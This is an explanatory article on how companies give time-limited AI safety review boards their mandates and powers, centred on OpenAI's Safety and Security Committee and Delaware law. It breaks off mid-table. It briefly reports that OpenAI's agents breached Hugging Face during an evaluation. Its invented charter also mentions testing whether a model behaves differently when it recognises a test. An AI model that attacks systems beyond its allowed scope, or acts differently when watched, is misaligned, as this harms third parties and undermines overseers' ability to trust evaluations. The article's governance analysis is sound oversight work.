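# Mandates and powers of time-limited AI safety review boards inside companies

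## What is a time-limited AI safety review board?

A time-limited AI safety review board is a group that a company appoints to examine the safety of its AI systems or of how it builds and releases them. The board itself, or its main task, has a stated end date or end point. Its members may be company directors, employees or outsiders. Much of the work concerns releases, because a company can still repair or withhold a model (a trained AI system) while only its own staff use it, and accidents and misuse are harder to prevent after release. For this reason, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats the release decision as one of the most important points at which oversight can reduce risk.

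A review board is different from a board of directors, which holds legal authority over the company. Companies use "board", "council", "committee" and "group" almost interchangeably for review bodies, so a body's name is a poor guide to its power. It is more useful to ask who appointed the body, when its work ends and, above all, what the company must do once the body reaches a view.

### Who holds authority in a company

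OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a Delaware corporation, like many large American companies, so Delaware law is a good guide to the usual division of power. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who manage it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. The directors or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) determine how the company chooses its officers, the executives who run it from day to day. The law creates no separate post of safety reviewer, so a review body has only the power that shareholders, directors or officers give it, and whoever gave it that power can usually take it back.

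In Delaware, directors can delegate power to a board committee of one or more directors. The committee can exercise all the powers of the full board over the business, as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, but it cannot amend the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. A nonprofit corporation without shareholders can set different rules in its certificate of incorporation. Two committees with the same name may therefore have quite different powers, and a reader needs the resolution or bylaws to know what each can do.

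OpenAI has an extra layer, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its founding documents. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, a power that ordinarily belongs to shareholders. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board rather than of the company whose models it reviews, so its authority over that company depends partly on agreements between the two.

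### Where a review body can sit

A company can give the work to a management committee, which consists of employees, instead of a board committee. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, with about 20 members, is an older example of a body that advises a company's leaders on AI. Schuett and colleagues write that employees learn what is going on more easily than outsiders do, but that senior managers can disband an internal body at their discretion and its members have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

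Panels of outsiders usually only advise. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers and clinicians who advise the company on its users' mental health, but it also states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". A contract can give outsiders binding powers. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that engages the board's members. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding powers. They point out that the worst legal consequence for a company that defied such a board would be liability under the contract.

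### Three kinds of time limit

Some time-limited bodies end on a set date. In 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the members would serve over the course of that year and meet four times, starting in April. Google called this the "inaugural" council, so a successor might have followed, but the terms of these eight members were due to end with the year. Google ended the council early, on 4 April. A body with an expiry date ends without any action by the company, and anyone who wants it to continue has to obtain a new decision.

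A standing committee can have a deadline for its first task without being time-limited itself. When OpenAI's directors formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that "a first task" would be to evaluate and develop the company's processes and safeguards over the next 90 days, after which the committee would bring recommendations to the full board. The 26 August deadline applied to this task, not to the committee, which had no end date and has since acquired powers over releases. Once such a task is over, the committee's next work still has to be decided, but the committee continues unless someone moves to dissolve it.

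Other bodies have no closing date and end when they have answered a question. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety risks, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit, and the team published its findings. Such an inquiry can still run short of time if the company under examination decides how many days it gets. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers first had two days on site, and two later invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

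A review can combine these types of limit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside organisations that would examine its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, so the work has both a closing date and a question to answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI links the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The assessors' terms concern access to evidence and publication, and they are not a board in the ordinary sense.

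### A ladder of authority

A board's power doesn't depend on how long it lasts, so a three-month panel may be able to stop a release while a permanent one may only be able to comment. It helps to rank the possible powers from weakest to strongest.

The weakest right is the right *to be informed*. The SSC's chair has this right at OpenAI Group. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he is not on the company's board, but he may attend all board and committee meetings and receives the information that directors regularly receive. The OpenAI Foundation has since made another SSC member, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a non-voting observer on the same board. An observer can ask awkward questions and report the answers to the committee.

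A body with the power *to recommend* gives advice that the company can refuse. For example, if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends a further safeguard before a launch, the executives may reject it.

The next level of power is the right to a written answer, which lawyers call "comply or explain". The company must follow the board's recommendation or give written reasons for refusing. If a board advises postponing a model by a month, the company may still launch on time, but it must write down its reasons so that others can test them later. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, want AI companies to accept a duty of this type. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they argue that an overseer needs the power to make binding decisions and to require public responses to its non-binding recommendations.

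A body with the right *to delay* can hold up a release, but only until the company has addressed stated concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) attributes this power to the SSC, which exercises it "along with the full board". How much the right restrains the company depends largely on who decides whether the concerns have been addressed.

With a right *to approve*, a model can't be released until the board acts, whereas a right to delay lets the release go ahead unless the board intervenes. In a 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group would give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

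The strongest power is the power *to direct*, where the body orders a step and the company must take it. Under the same memorandum, the SSC can require mitigation measures (steps that reduce a risk), up to and including a halt to a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Without the power to go beyond those thresholds, the committee could do little more than enforce limits that OpenAI's management had drafted.

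One body can hold several levels of power. Under a single agreement, the SSC's chair observes, while the committee approves and directs. Bodies with less power can still have influence. Schuett and colleagues note that advisers can publish their views or resign in protest, as nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, did in 2022. Such pressure works only if the company minds the publicity. The word "oversight" is ambiguous because it can apply to every level of power. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI presents material changes to the SSC "for oversight", but that phrase alone does not establish whether the committee could refuse them.

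### Review and operation

A board reviews when it judges a plan or a model, and operates when it orders that something be done. If it receives information, makes recommendations or gets written answers, it is only reviewing. Delaying or approving a plan is also review, because the board can block what other people want to do but starts nothing itself. Once it issues directions, it is operating, because engineers must then change a model, a safeguard or a schedule on its instructions.

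Under OpenAI's present procedure, management keeps most operational control. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company's determinations at these stages "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, which leaves open how often either committee takes part. There is a practical case for this division of labour, since part-time reviewers seldom know enough to run a training programme, and a reviewer who orders a particular fix must later judge a result that is partly their own. The drawback is that a reviewer's verdict has no effect until somebody with operational control acts on it.

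### The main bodies and the public record

Few AI bodies are strictly temporary. Of the eight in the table, Google's council and Apollo's assessment had a fixed period from the start, and the Hugging Face inquiry was set up to answer a specific question. The other five are or were standing bodies. The last column gives the highest rung for which there is public evidence.

| Body | Company | Dates | Time limit | Highest rung |
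|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google | Planned for 2019; ended 4 April 2019 | Expiry date | Recommend |
| AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Axon | About 2019 to June 2022 | None (standing) | Recommend |
| Oversight Board | Meta | Since 2019 | None (standing) | Direct, on content decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | Since May 2024 | Standing, with a 90-day first task | Direct |
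| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | In operation in 2026 | None (standing) | Recommend |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | Since October 2025 | None stated | Recommend |
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Ended with its findings | Informed, with published findings |
| Apollo Research assessment | OpenAI | Four months, agreed November 2026 | Expiry date and two reports | Informed, with published findings |

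That column is less certain than it looks, because many charters (the documents that set a body's purpose, powers, members and term) are unpublished. The SSC's authority, for example, rests on a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024, and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General quotes only one phrase of it. One day after the consent, OpenAI described the committee's power as a power to delay releases. Thirteen months later, the memorandum described it as an existing power to halt them. These public descriptions don't show whether the consent covered both powers from the start or the committee's power grew in between. OpenAI also agreed to give the Attorney General the contract behind the approval right, but the memorandum does not require its publication.

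## How is such a board set up, and what must its charter settle?

A company can set up a review board through a resolution of its directors, a charter issued by its managers, or a contract with outsiders. Each of these limits the review board's power, because nobody can delegate more authority than they have. Within those limits, the charter must settle who sits on the board, what they may see, how they make decisions, and what happens to their work when the board's term ends.

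### A resolution of the directors

Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code lets a board delegate its powers to a committee of directors. In companies incorporated before July 1996, a majority of the whole board must vote for the committee, unless the company has opted into the newer rule. In newer companies, an ordinary board vote is enough. The committee holds the board's powers "to the extent provided in the resolution", so its authority depends on the wording. A mandate to "oversee safety" leaves room for dispute over whether the committee may stop a launch. Granting it the board's full power to approve, delay or forbid the release of any model removes that doubt.

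The statute limits what such committees can do about shareholder votes and bylaws. These limits don't normally cover model releases, so directors can let a committee make the final decision on a release. The bylaw limit also prevents a committee from extending its own term by writing itself into the bylaws.

Directors can also act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing, whereas a resolution at a meeting needs only a majority of those present. A director may sign a consent up to 60 days before it takes effect, which lets a company finish the paperwork before the committee's first day. The signed consent goes into the minutes, which outsiders don't normally see. OpenAI has not published the consent that gave the SSC its powers.

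A temporary committee can hold the board's full power. Delaware companies have long formed special litigation committees to decide what should happen to a lawsuit that a shareholder has brought on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. The Delaware judge Laster (2016), in *Obeid v. Hogan*, recounts the leading case, *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981). Four years into a lawsuit, a company's board put two new outside directors on such a committee and made the committee's decision binding. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a board could delegate this much power. It also told trial judges to examine the committee's independence and the quality of its investigation, because its members were judging the colleagues who had appointed them. Directors who review an AI release that their fellow directors want are in a similar position.

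### Boards that mix directors with other people

*Obeid v. Hogan* concerned a committee whose only member was not a director. Three men owned two companies. One of them, William Obeid, sued the other two on the companies' behalf, and the defendants hired a retired federal judge to decide what to do with the claims. They signed an engagement letter with him but never passed a formal resolution or made him a director. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that he could not serve. The companies were not corporations, but one had copied the language of section 141(c) into its founding agreement, so the court looked to corporate law. It held that a board can give a committee of directors all its authority over a matter but can't give that full authority to an officer or an outsider.

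The ruling has limits because it dealt with a lawsuit in which the people delegating had a personal stake. The court distinguished that from ordinary business, which boards routinely leave to officers, employees and advisers. Releasing a product is usually ordinary business, so a company could probably let a mixed group of directors, staff and outsiders hold up a launch, provided that the group answers to the board of directors. It could not safely give that group the final say.

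Where a nonprofit controls an AI company, local law affects how much power a committee with outside members can hold. Under the D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia*, an advisory committee may include people who are not directors but may not exercise any of the board of directors' powers. New York's law, in the text that Erie County publishes, allows committees with outside members, but they cannot bind the board. In California, by contrast, a committee that includes non-directors can receive substantial management powers if the directors delegate with care, consider the members' skills and keep reasonable oversight, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California*.

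Having both directors and non-directors on a committee creates practical problems even where it is lawful. The British law firm Lewis Silkin warns in *Can / should someone who is not a director be invited* that directors owe the company statutory duties, including a duty of independent judgment, which other committee members don't share. Members would then carry different legal responsibility for the same vote, and may also have different access to information.

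The simplest solution is to let everyone join the discussion but give only the directors a vote. A company can also have a separate panel of experts report to a committee of directors. This appeals to directors because Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects them when they rely in good faith on a report from an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. A third option is to make an outsider a director. Delaware doesn't require directors to own shares, but the outsider takes on a director's full duties for what may be a three-month job.

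### A charter from management

A chief executive who has the authority to release a model can promise not to do so without a committee's signature, but can also withdraw that promise. A charter from management therefore gives the committee only as much power as management is willing to leave it, unless the directors add a rule of their own, such as requiring the chief executive to go to them first before overruling the committee. A management charter can be set up quickly because managers can appoint employees and instruct other staff to open their files without a board meeting.

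Management still has authority over much of the industry's safety work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the safety policies of 12 developers, found a board-level risk committee at only three, one of which, Anthropic, had no committee designated for the purpose. In most of the companies, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. The Accord instead calls for an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they describe, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A committee of employees would not meet that description, even with a good charter.

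### A contract with outside members

A contract can give outsiders rights that managers can't simply withdraw, such as access to a model, a fee, permission to publish or, as at Meta, the power to overrule the company. It is harder to say how far a contract can bind the directors, since section 141(a) gives them the authority to manage the business.

The best-known test of this question concerned the bank Moelis & Company. According to Morris James' *Boards of Directors*, a law firm's case digest, the bank's founder signed an agreement with it one day before its shares began trading. The directors needed his approval for eighteen categories of decision and could form committees only if his designees sat on them. The Court of Chancery struck these terms down in 2024. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander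 and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

Timing was decisive because the Supreme Court classed the terms as voidable. A court may set aside voidable terms, but the company can also ratify them, and a challenger who waits too long can lose. Void terms would have had no such protection. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that a term is void only if the company had no lawful way to adopt it. Section 141(a) provides a lawful way because it lets a company assign board powers to other people in its certificate of incorporation.

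By then the legislature had already amended section 122(18), which deals with contracts between a company and its shareholders. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) describes the 2024 ruling as the catalyst for the amendment. The change helps a shareholder that wants approval rights over a company's decisions, but it is less clear that it helps a panel of scientists who own no shares. The panel's powers would be more secure in the certificate of incorporation, although changing the certificate normally takes a shareholder vote, which is a lot of trouble for a body that will last three months. A short-lived outside panel that needs power over a release will therefore do better if a committee of directors holds that power and acts on the panel's findings.

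### Responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues describe five choices in designing an ethics board, beginning with its responsibilities. They list six possible ones: advising the directors, overseeing releases and research publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. They wrote mainly about permanent boards, and several of their arguments carry different weight for a board with a deadline.

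Each of these roles has drawbacks. Reviewing risk management is most useful at a company without an internal audit team, but it takes expertise and time that part-time members seldom have. If a board helps assess risks, other teams may rely on it and do their own assessments less thoroughly. Schuett and colleagues consider the whistleblower role very promising, but so delicate that a board could easily make matters worse.

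A temporary board is best suited to work with a natural end, such as examining a company's testing procedures once and reporting on them. If it oversees releases, it sees only the models that come up during its term, and the company controls the release schedule. Handling whistleblower reports is the worst fit, because an employee who reports a problem may still need protection after the board has dissolved. A temporary board can receive such reports, but its charter should name a permanent body to take over each case.

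### Legal structure

An outside board can be a nonprofit or a for-profit company, and its reviewers can be its directors, its contractors or contractors of the AI company. Schuett and colleagues see outside boards as more independent and more credible, and suggest that one board might serve several companies and build expertise. But they expect few companies to accept one, and outsiders start without employees' inside knowledge.

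Start-up time matters more when a board's term is short. Setting up a trust and a separate company, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, would take too long for a three-month review. A company can avoid this delay by contracting directly with an existing evaluation organisation, which already has staff and a legal identity. A standing body can also form a temporary committee from within. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an ethics board that forms a committee to advise on a single merger. Similarly, Delaware law normally lets a committee of directors delegate any or all of its powers to a subcommittee of its own members, so a standing safety committee could start a 90-day inquiry without going back to the full board.

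### Membership

The company's directors can choose the first members, as Axon's did, or leave the choice to a formation committee, as Meta did. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a formation committee, because a bad first choice can make the whole board fail. Google's council included two controversial appointees, and employees petitioned for their removal. The board usually selects later members itself, which stops the company from changing the board's direction over time.

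Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues surveyed had between 10 and 20 members. Large boards can take on more cases, while small ones agree more easily but suffer more from a single conflict of interest. Technical, ethical and legal knowledge all help. So does seniority if the board can only advise, since executives are more likely to listen to senior people. Members' hours and pay vary widely. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, whereas members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary.

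A 90-day board has little time to replace members, so it makes sense to choose a small group and one or two reserves before the term begins. Schuett and colleagues doubt that many qualified people would work full-time on an ethics board. A fixed term could help, because a university or employer can spare someone for three months more easily than for three years.

Schuett and colleagues would allow a board member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for their views on the issues before the board. On a short-lived board this protection may not be enough, because the company can wait for an awkward member's term to end. An employee who has criticised a launch then returns to a manager who wanted it, and an outsider may hope for another contract. The charter should therefore also protect members after their term,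 for instance by barring retaliation for a year and letting someone outside the employee's department decide on their next promotion.

Resignations can also change who decides. In Delaware, a committee's default quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on it, so if two members of a three-person committee leave, the third can act alone unless the resolution sets a higher quorum.

### Decision-making

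A board needs rules on majorities, quorum, abstentions, conflicts of interest and who may call a meeting. Schuett and colleagues warn that these rules can seem like formalities but can decide outcomes. If the required majority or quorum is too high, the board may be unable to adopt a decision. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board gives at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings, which would use up more than half of a 90-day term, and normally two days' notice of remote ones.

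They argue that binding decisions are likely to be more effective, but that many companies would resist them. One compromise is to let the company's directors override the board if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. Whether a temporary board should have binding power is a separate question, but its charter must at least specify what happens if the board misses a deadline. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let a company get its product through by sending the board more material than it can review in time, while treating it as refusal would let a slow or divided board hold up a harmless product indefinitely. Committees that monitor clinical trials settle comparable questions in a charter before they see results, when nobody knows whom the rules will favour.

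The charter should also set a publication date in advance. Google's council planned to publish a summary of its discussions, and Axon's board issued two annual reports. A standing board that disagrees with the company about a passage can keep negotiating or return to the subject next year, but a temporary board loses its bargaining position when its term ends. Its charter can therefore limit the company's deletions to narrow grounds such as security, and let members state publicly how much the company removed. Yoshino and Lemos likewise want overseers of AI companies to publish reasoned opinions. They criticise the trust that helps oversee Anthropic because its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms.

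### Resources

A company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer indirect funding, such as the trust through which Meta pays for its Oversight Board several years in advance. According to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and it has since extended its support. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* relays a report that Meta had considered abandoning the board, even though the company had carried out 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. A trust protects a board until the money runs out, but the board's future still depends on the company. A company can easily avoid this problem with a temporary board by depositing the entire budget on the first day. Yoshino and Lemos ask for funding that a company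 can't claw back.

Information is harder for a board to secure than money. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may withhold facts, present them selectively, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. They suggest combining sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees, and checking them against each other. But trust takes months to build, and a short-term board may not have enough time. Delays also matter more to such a board. A two-week wait for a password would barely affect a standing committee but would use up about a sixth of a 90-day board's term.

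Access should therefore start on the first day, and the charter should specify that it includes named document stores, the models themselves, internal test results and the right to interview staff without a manager present. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which is a useful standard for comparison.

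Boards can also hire law firms, auditors or academics who try to break a model's safeguards. Schuett and colleagues caution that this may only duplicate checks the company has already commissioned. Administrative help may be worth more to a time-limited board. At Axon, an outside organisation, the Policing Project, ran meetings, did research and drafted reports, which left the board's members free to focus on the questions themselves.

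### An invented example: a 90-day charter

The directors of Larkfield AI, an invented company, want a check on how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. They pass a resolution that creates a committee of three directors and gives it the board's full power over releases. Four outside experts and two employees form a panel that investigates and reports to the committee. Only the three directors vote, and two of them must be present for a vote, even if one resigns. Larkfield deposits the panel's fees in advance. It can dismiss a panel member only for a breach of confidentiality or a hidden conflict of interest, and only if all three directors agree.

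| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the term | February | Members sign confidentiality terms and test their accounts |
| 1 | 1 March | The panel receives the same access to models, documents and staff as Larkfield's own safety team |
| 10 | 10 March | Larkfield publishes the charter, the members' names and the questions under review |
| 40 | 9 April | Interim report to all directors, with urgent findings and a list of any refused requests for access |
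| 70 | 9 May | Final report to all directors |
| 84 | 23 May | The directors accept each recommendation, with a responsible executive and a date, or refuse it with written reasons |
| 90 | 29 May | Larkfield publishes the report and the reply, and the committee ends |

The final report comes on day 70 so that the panel still has its access and standing when the directors reply. If the panel reported on day 90, it would no longer exist when the directors replied, and nobody would have the standing to object if a reply missed the point. The charter also extends the calendar if access is late, so that Larkfield does not gain from its own delay. If the accounts start working five days late, every later date moves by five days and the term ends on 3 June.

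Under a separate rule, Larkfield must give the committee a complete safety file at least 21 days before it releases a model. The committee then has 14 days to approve the release, refuse it or set conditions, which leaves at least a week for small repairs before the release date. If the committee misses its deadline, the model stays on hold and the full board of directors decides. The 21-day requirement prevents the company from overloading the committee with documents at the last minute, and the referral to the directors gives the company a way past a deadlock.

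The last release this rule can cover is one planned for 5 June, with its file due on 15 May and the decision due on 29 May, the committee's final day. Larkfield could avoid the rule by moving the launch to 8 June. A longer notice period would not prevent this, because some date will always fall just outside the term. The charter therefore adds another rule that applies to the findings.

On day 90, the temporary committee decides what happens to each unresolved finding. For example, if it has shown that a filter against requests for weapons instructions fails in several languages, and engineers have not yet repaired the filter, the finding passes to the directors' standing audit committee with the name of the responsible executive and a deadline. Any unreleased model with the faulty filter stays on hold until the audit committee confirms the repair, whatever the model's launch date. The resolution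 has to grant the audit committee this power from the start, because the temporary committee will not be there to enforce the hold.

Suppose the panel has also been testing whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and has run out of time. The final report must list this inquiry as unfinished and describe the missing evidence, because a reader could otherwise mistake the lack of a finding for a clean result. An unfinished inquiry doesn't delay a release by itself. If it did, the panel could block a model merely by opening a question on day 89. Larkfield must keep the files and the test setup for a year, and the directors must state in writing who will complete the work or why nobody will.

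All of these protections depend on a resolution that Larkfield's directors can rewrite, because section 141(c) doesn't require a board to keep a committee's powers unchanged until the committee's term ends. The directors can therefore weaken the committee, but the charter requires the company to publish any change within two days.

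## How did OpenAI's safety committee go from a 90-day review to power over releases?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with a 90-day review and could only make recommendations. By October 2025, OpenAI had agreed with two state attorneys general that the committee could halt the release of a model. This is the best-documented case of a review body at an AI company gaining authority after its first assignment, although OpenAI has not published the two documents that set out this authority in full.

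### May 2024: a committee that could only recommend

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees and investors revolted, Altman soon returned, and directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever resigned from the board. Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company in May 2024, according to TIME. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control if they surpassed human intelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team after the two left. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" before safety.

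The board formed the SSC later that month. In its announcement, OpenAI cited its next frontier model, which it had recently begun to train, and mentioned none of these events. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee. Its other members were three directors, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five employees: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. A fifth director, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, joined in June. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including two former cybersecurity officials.

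Six of the original nine members worked for OpenAI, and some ran the teams whose work the committee was about to evaluate. Madry, for example, was head of preparedness, and Weng was head of safety systems. They already knew the company's procedures, which was an advantage in a 90-day review, but they were also judging their own work. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman's role could also attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticisms.

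The committee could make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions", but the announcement gave it no power to delay a model's release. Giving it the board's full authority would have been legally risky under Delaware law because its members included employees. The procedure was also somewhat circular, since Altman and Taylor would help write the recommendations as committee members and then consider them as members of the full board.

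The 90 days ended on 26 August 2024, and OpenAI published the results 21 days later, on 16 September. The committee may still have met its deadline, which was for reporting to the directors. OpenAI had promised to tell the public more after the directors finished their own review, for which it set no deadline. The date on which the directors received the recommendations is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 21 days was due to the committee and how much to the board.

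### September 2024: the review changes the committee

OpenAI announced that it was adopting the committee's recommendations in five areas, the first of which was independent governance. Under that recommendation, Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined OpenAI's board in August, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed.

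The other four areas were security, transparency, outside testing and the rules for launches. OpenAI planned to restrict information more tightly inside the company, hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams and consider a centre where AI companies could share information about cyber threats. It would look for more ways to explain its safety work and more opportunities for independent testing. It would also bring its safety rules into one framework with defined criteria for launching a model. Some of this work was already under way, such as the reports OpenAI publishes with new models, and several items were promises to explore or evaluate something. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board turned anything down, because OpenAI had committed in May to reporting only the recommendations it adopted.

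The announcement gave the committee two powers. The stronger was to approve the new framework, including the criteria a model must meet before launch. Its power over individual launches was less clear. The committee would oversee them "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. If the committee and the board each held that authority, a majority of the committee's four members might be enough to delay a model. If they had to act together, the committee needed the agreement of the board, on which Altman still sat.

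The committee also depended on management for information, since company leaders would brief it on the safety tests of "major" releases. OpenAI did not say who would decide which releases were major. The committee had already taken part in one such review, of the reasoning model o1. It looked at the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch and at the results of the safety tests. The o1 series was already public when OpenAI announced the committee's new form, so the review probably took place while Altman was still a member.

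### How independent was the new committee?

OpenAI called the reformed SSC an "independent Board oversight committee". Its members no longer included any employees, but all four were still directors of OpenAI, responsible for the success of the organisation whose launches they reviewed. Reporting the change, TIME recalled that Toner and McCauley, reflecting that May on the failed dismissal of Altman, had argued that a formally independent board was too weak a counterweight to the profit motive, and that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

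OpenAI did not answer this point when it announced the new committee. It came closest to an answer after the 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit and the for-profit company with almost the same directors. It said the overlap would let the mission and commercial success "advance together" and would avoid "fragmented governance". A critic could fairly reply that a safety committee is useful precisely when the mission and commercial success conflict.

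Company law provides a better defence, because giving outsiders the board's final say is legally risky. OpenAI removed the employees from the SSC and kept the directors, so the board could lawfully delegate a final decision to it. The objection still matters, because directors who can make a binding decision may be reluctant to make one against their colleagues.

### October 2025: two attorneys general write the power down

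In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company, and its safety committee would have had nothing to oversee. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, after the two offices intervened, OpenAI changed the plan to keep the new company, OpenAI Group, under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

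The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object to the restructuring. Paragraphs 8 to 11 and 14 of the memorandum matter most for the SSC.

Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider investors' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule applies to SSC members' decisions. If the company would lose a large contract by postponing a model for a month, the directors must leave that loss out of their reasoning. They could still argue that an early release serves the mission because people would benefit from the model sooner.

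Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC in the Foundation and quotes one power from the unpublished written consent of September 2024, "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes in the development and deployment of models. It also provides for the contract that gives the SSC its "effective approval right". The word "effective" leaves some doubt about whether the contract requires the committee's signature before a launch or achieves a similar result in another way, such as by letting the committee object within a certain time.

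Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair, Kolter, from OpenAI Group's board but makes him an observer there. It entitles him to the safety information the company gives its directors, but not to hear about problems that managers fail to report to them. The bar applies only to the chair, so other committee members may sit on both boards.

Paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. For example, OpenAI's rules might allow a launch if a model scores below a certain level on a test of hacking ability. If the model scores just below that level but the committee suspects that the test missed something, the committee can still demand stronger safeguards or stop the launch.

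The paragraph mentions releases but not training or internal testing. The committee's general oversight under paragraph 9 extends to "model development", and a required mitigation could presumably apply there too, but no published text expressly lets the SSC stop a training run. This gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of unreleased models.

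OpenAI's nonprofit must also notify the California Attorney General before it materially changes the SSC's authority. The memorandum does not require the Attorney General's consent to such a change or set a minimum notice period for it, though it requires at least 21 days' notice of some other changes, such as a sale of control.

Delaware's published summary closely matches these terms, but the state's Department of Justice calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety and security, a stronger description than any in the California document. The summary says the Delaware Attorney General will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" but does not single out the committee. It also does not mention the contract that creates the approval right, although critics of the restructuring who cite Delaware's full statement trace the right to a paragraph there too.

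Paragraph 14 of the memorandum required that, within a year, a second director serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Both states evidently wanted the SSC's chair to have at least one such colleague, but neither required that person to join the committee.

### Did the power grow, or only the wording?

The public descriptions of the committee's power became stronger between May 2024 and October 2025, but the chair has since used milder language.

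| Date | Source | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | OpenAI | Recommend to the full board |
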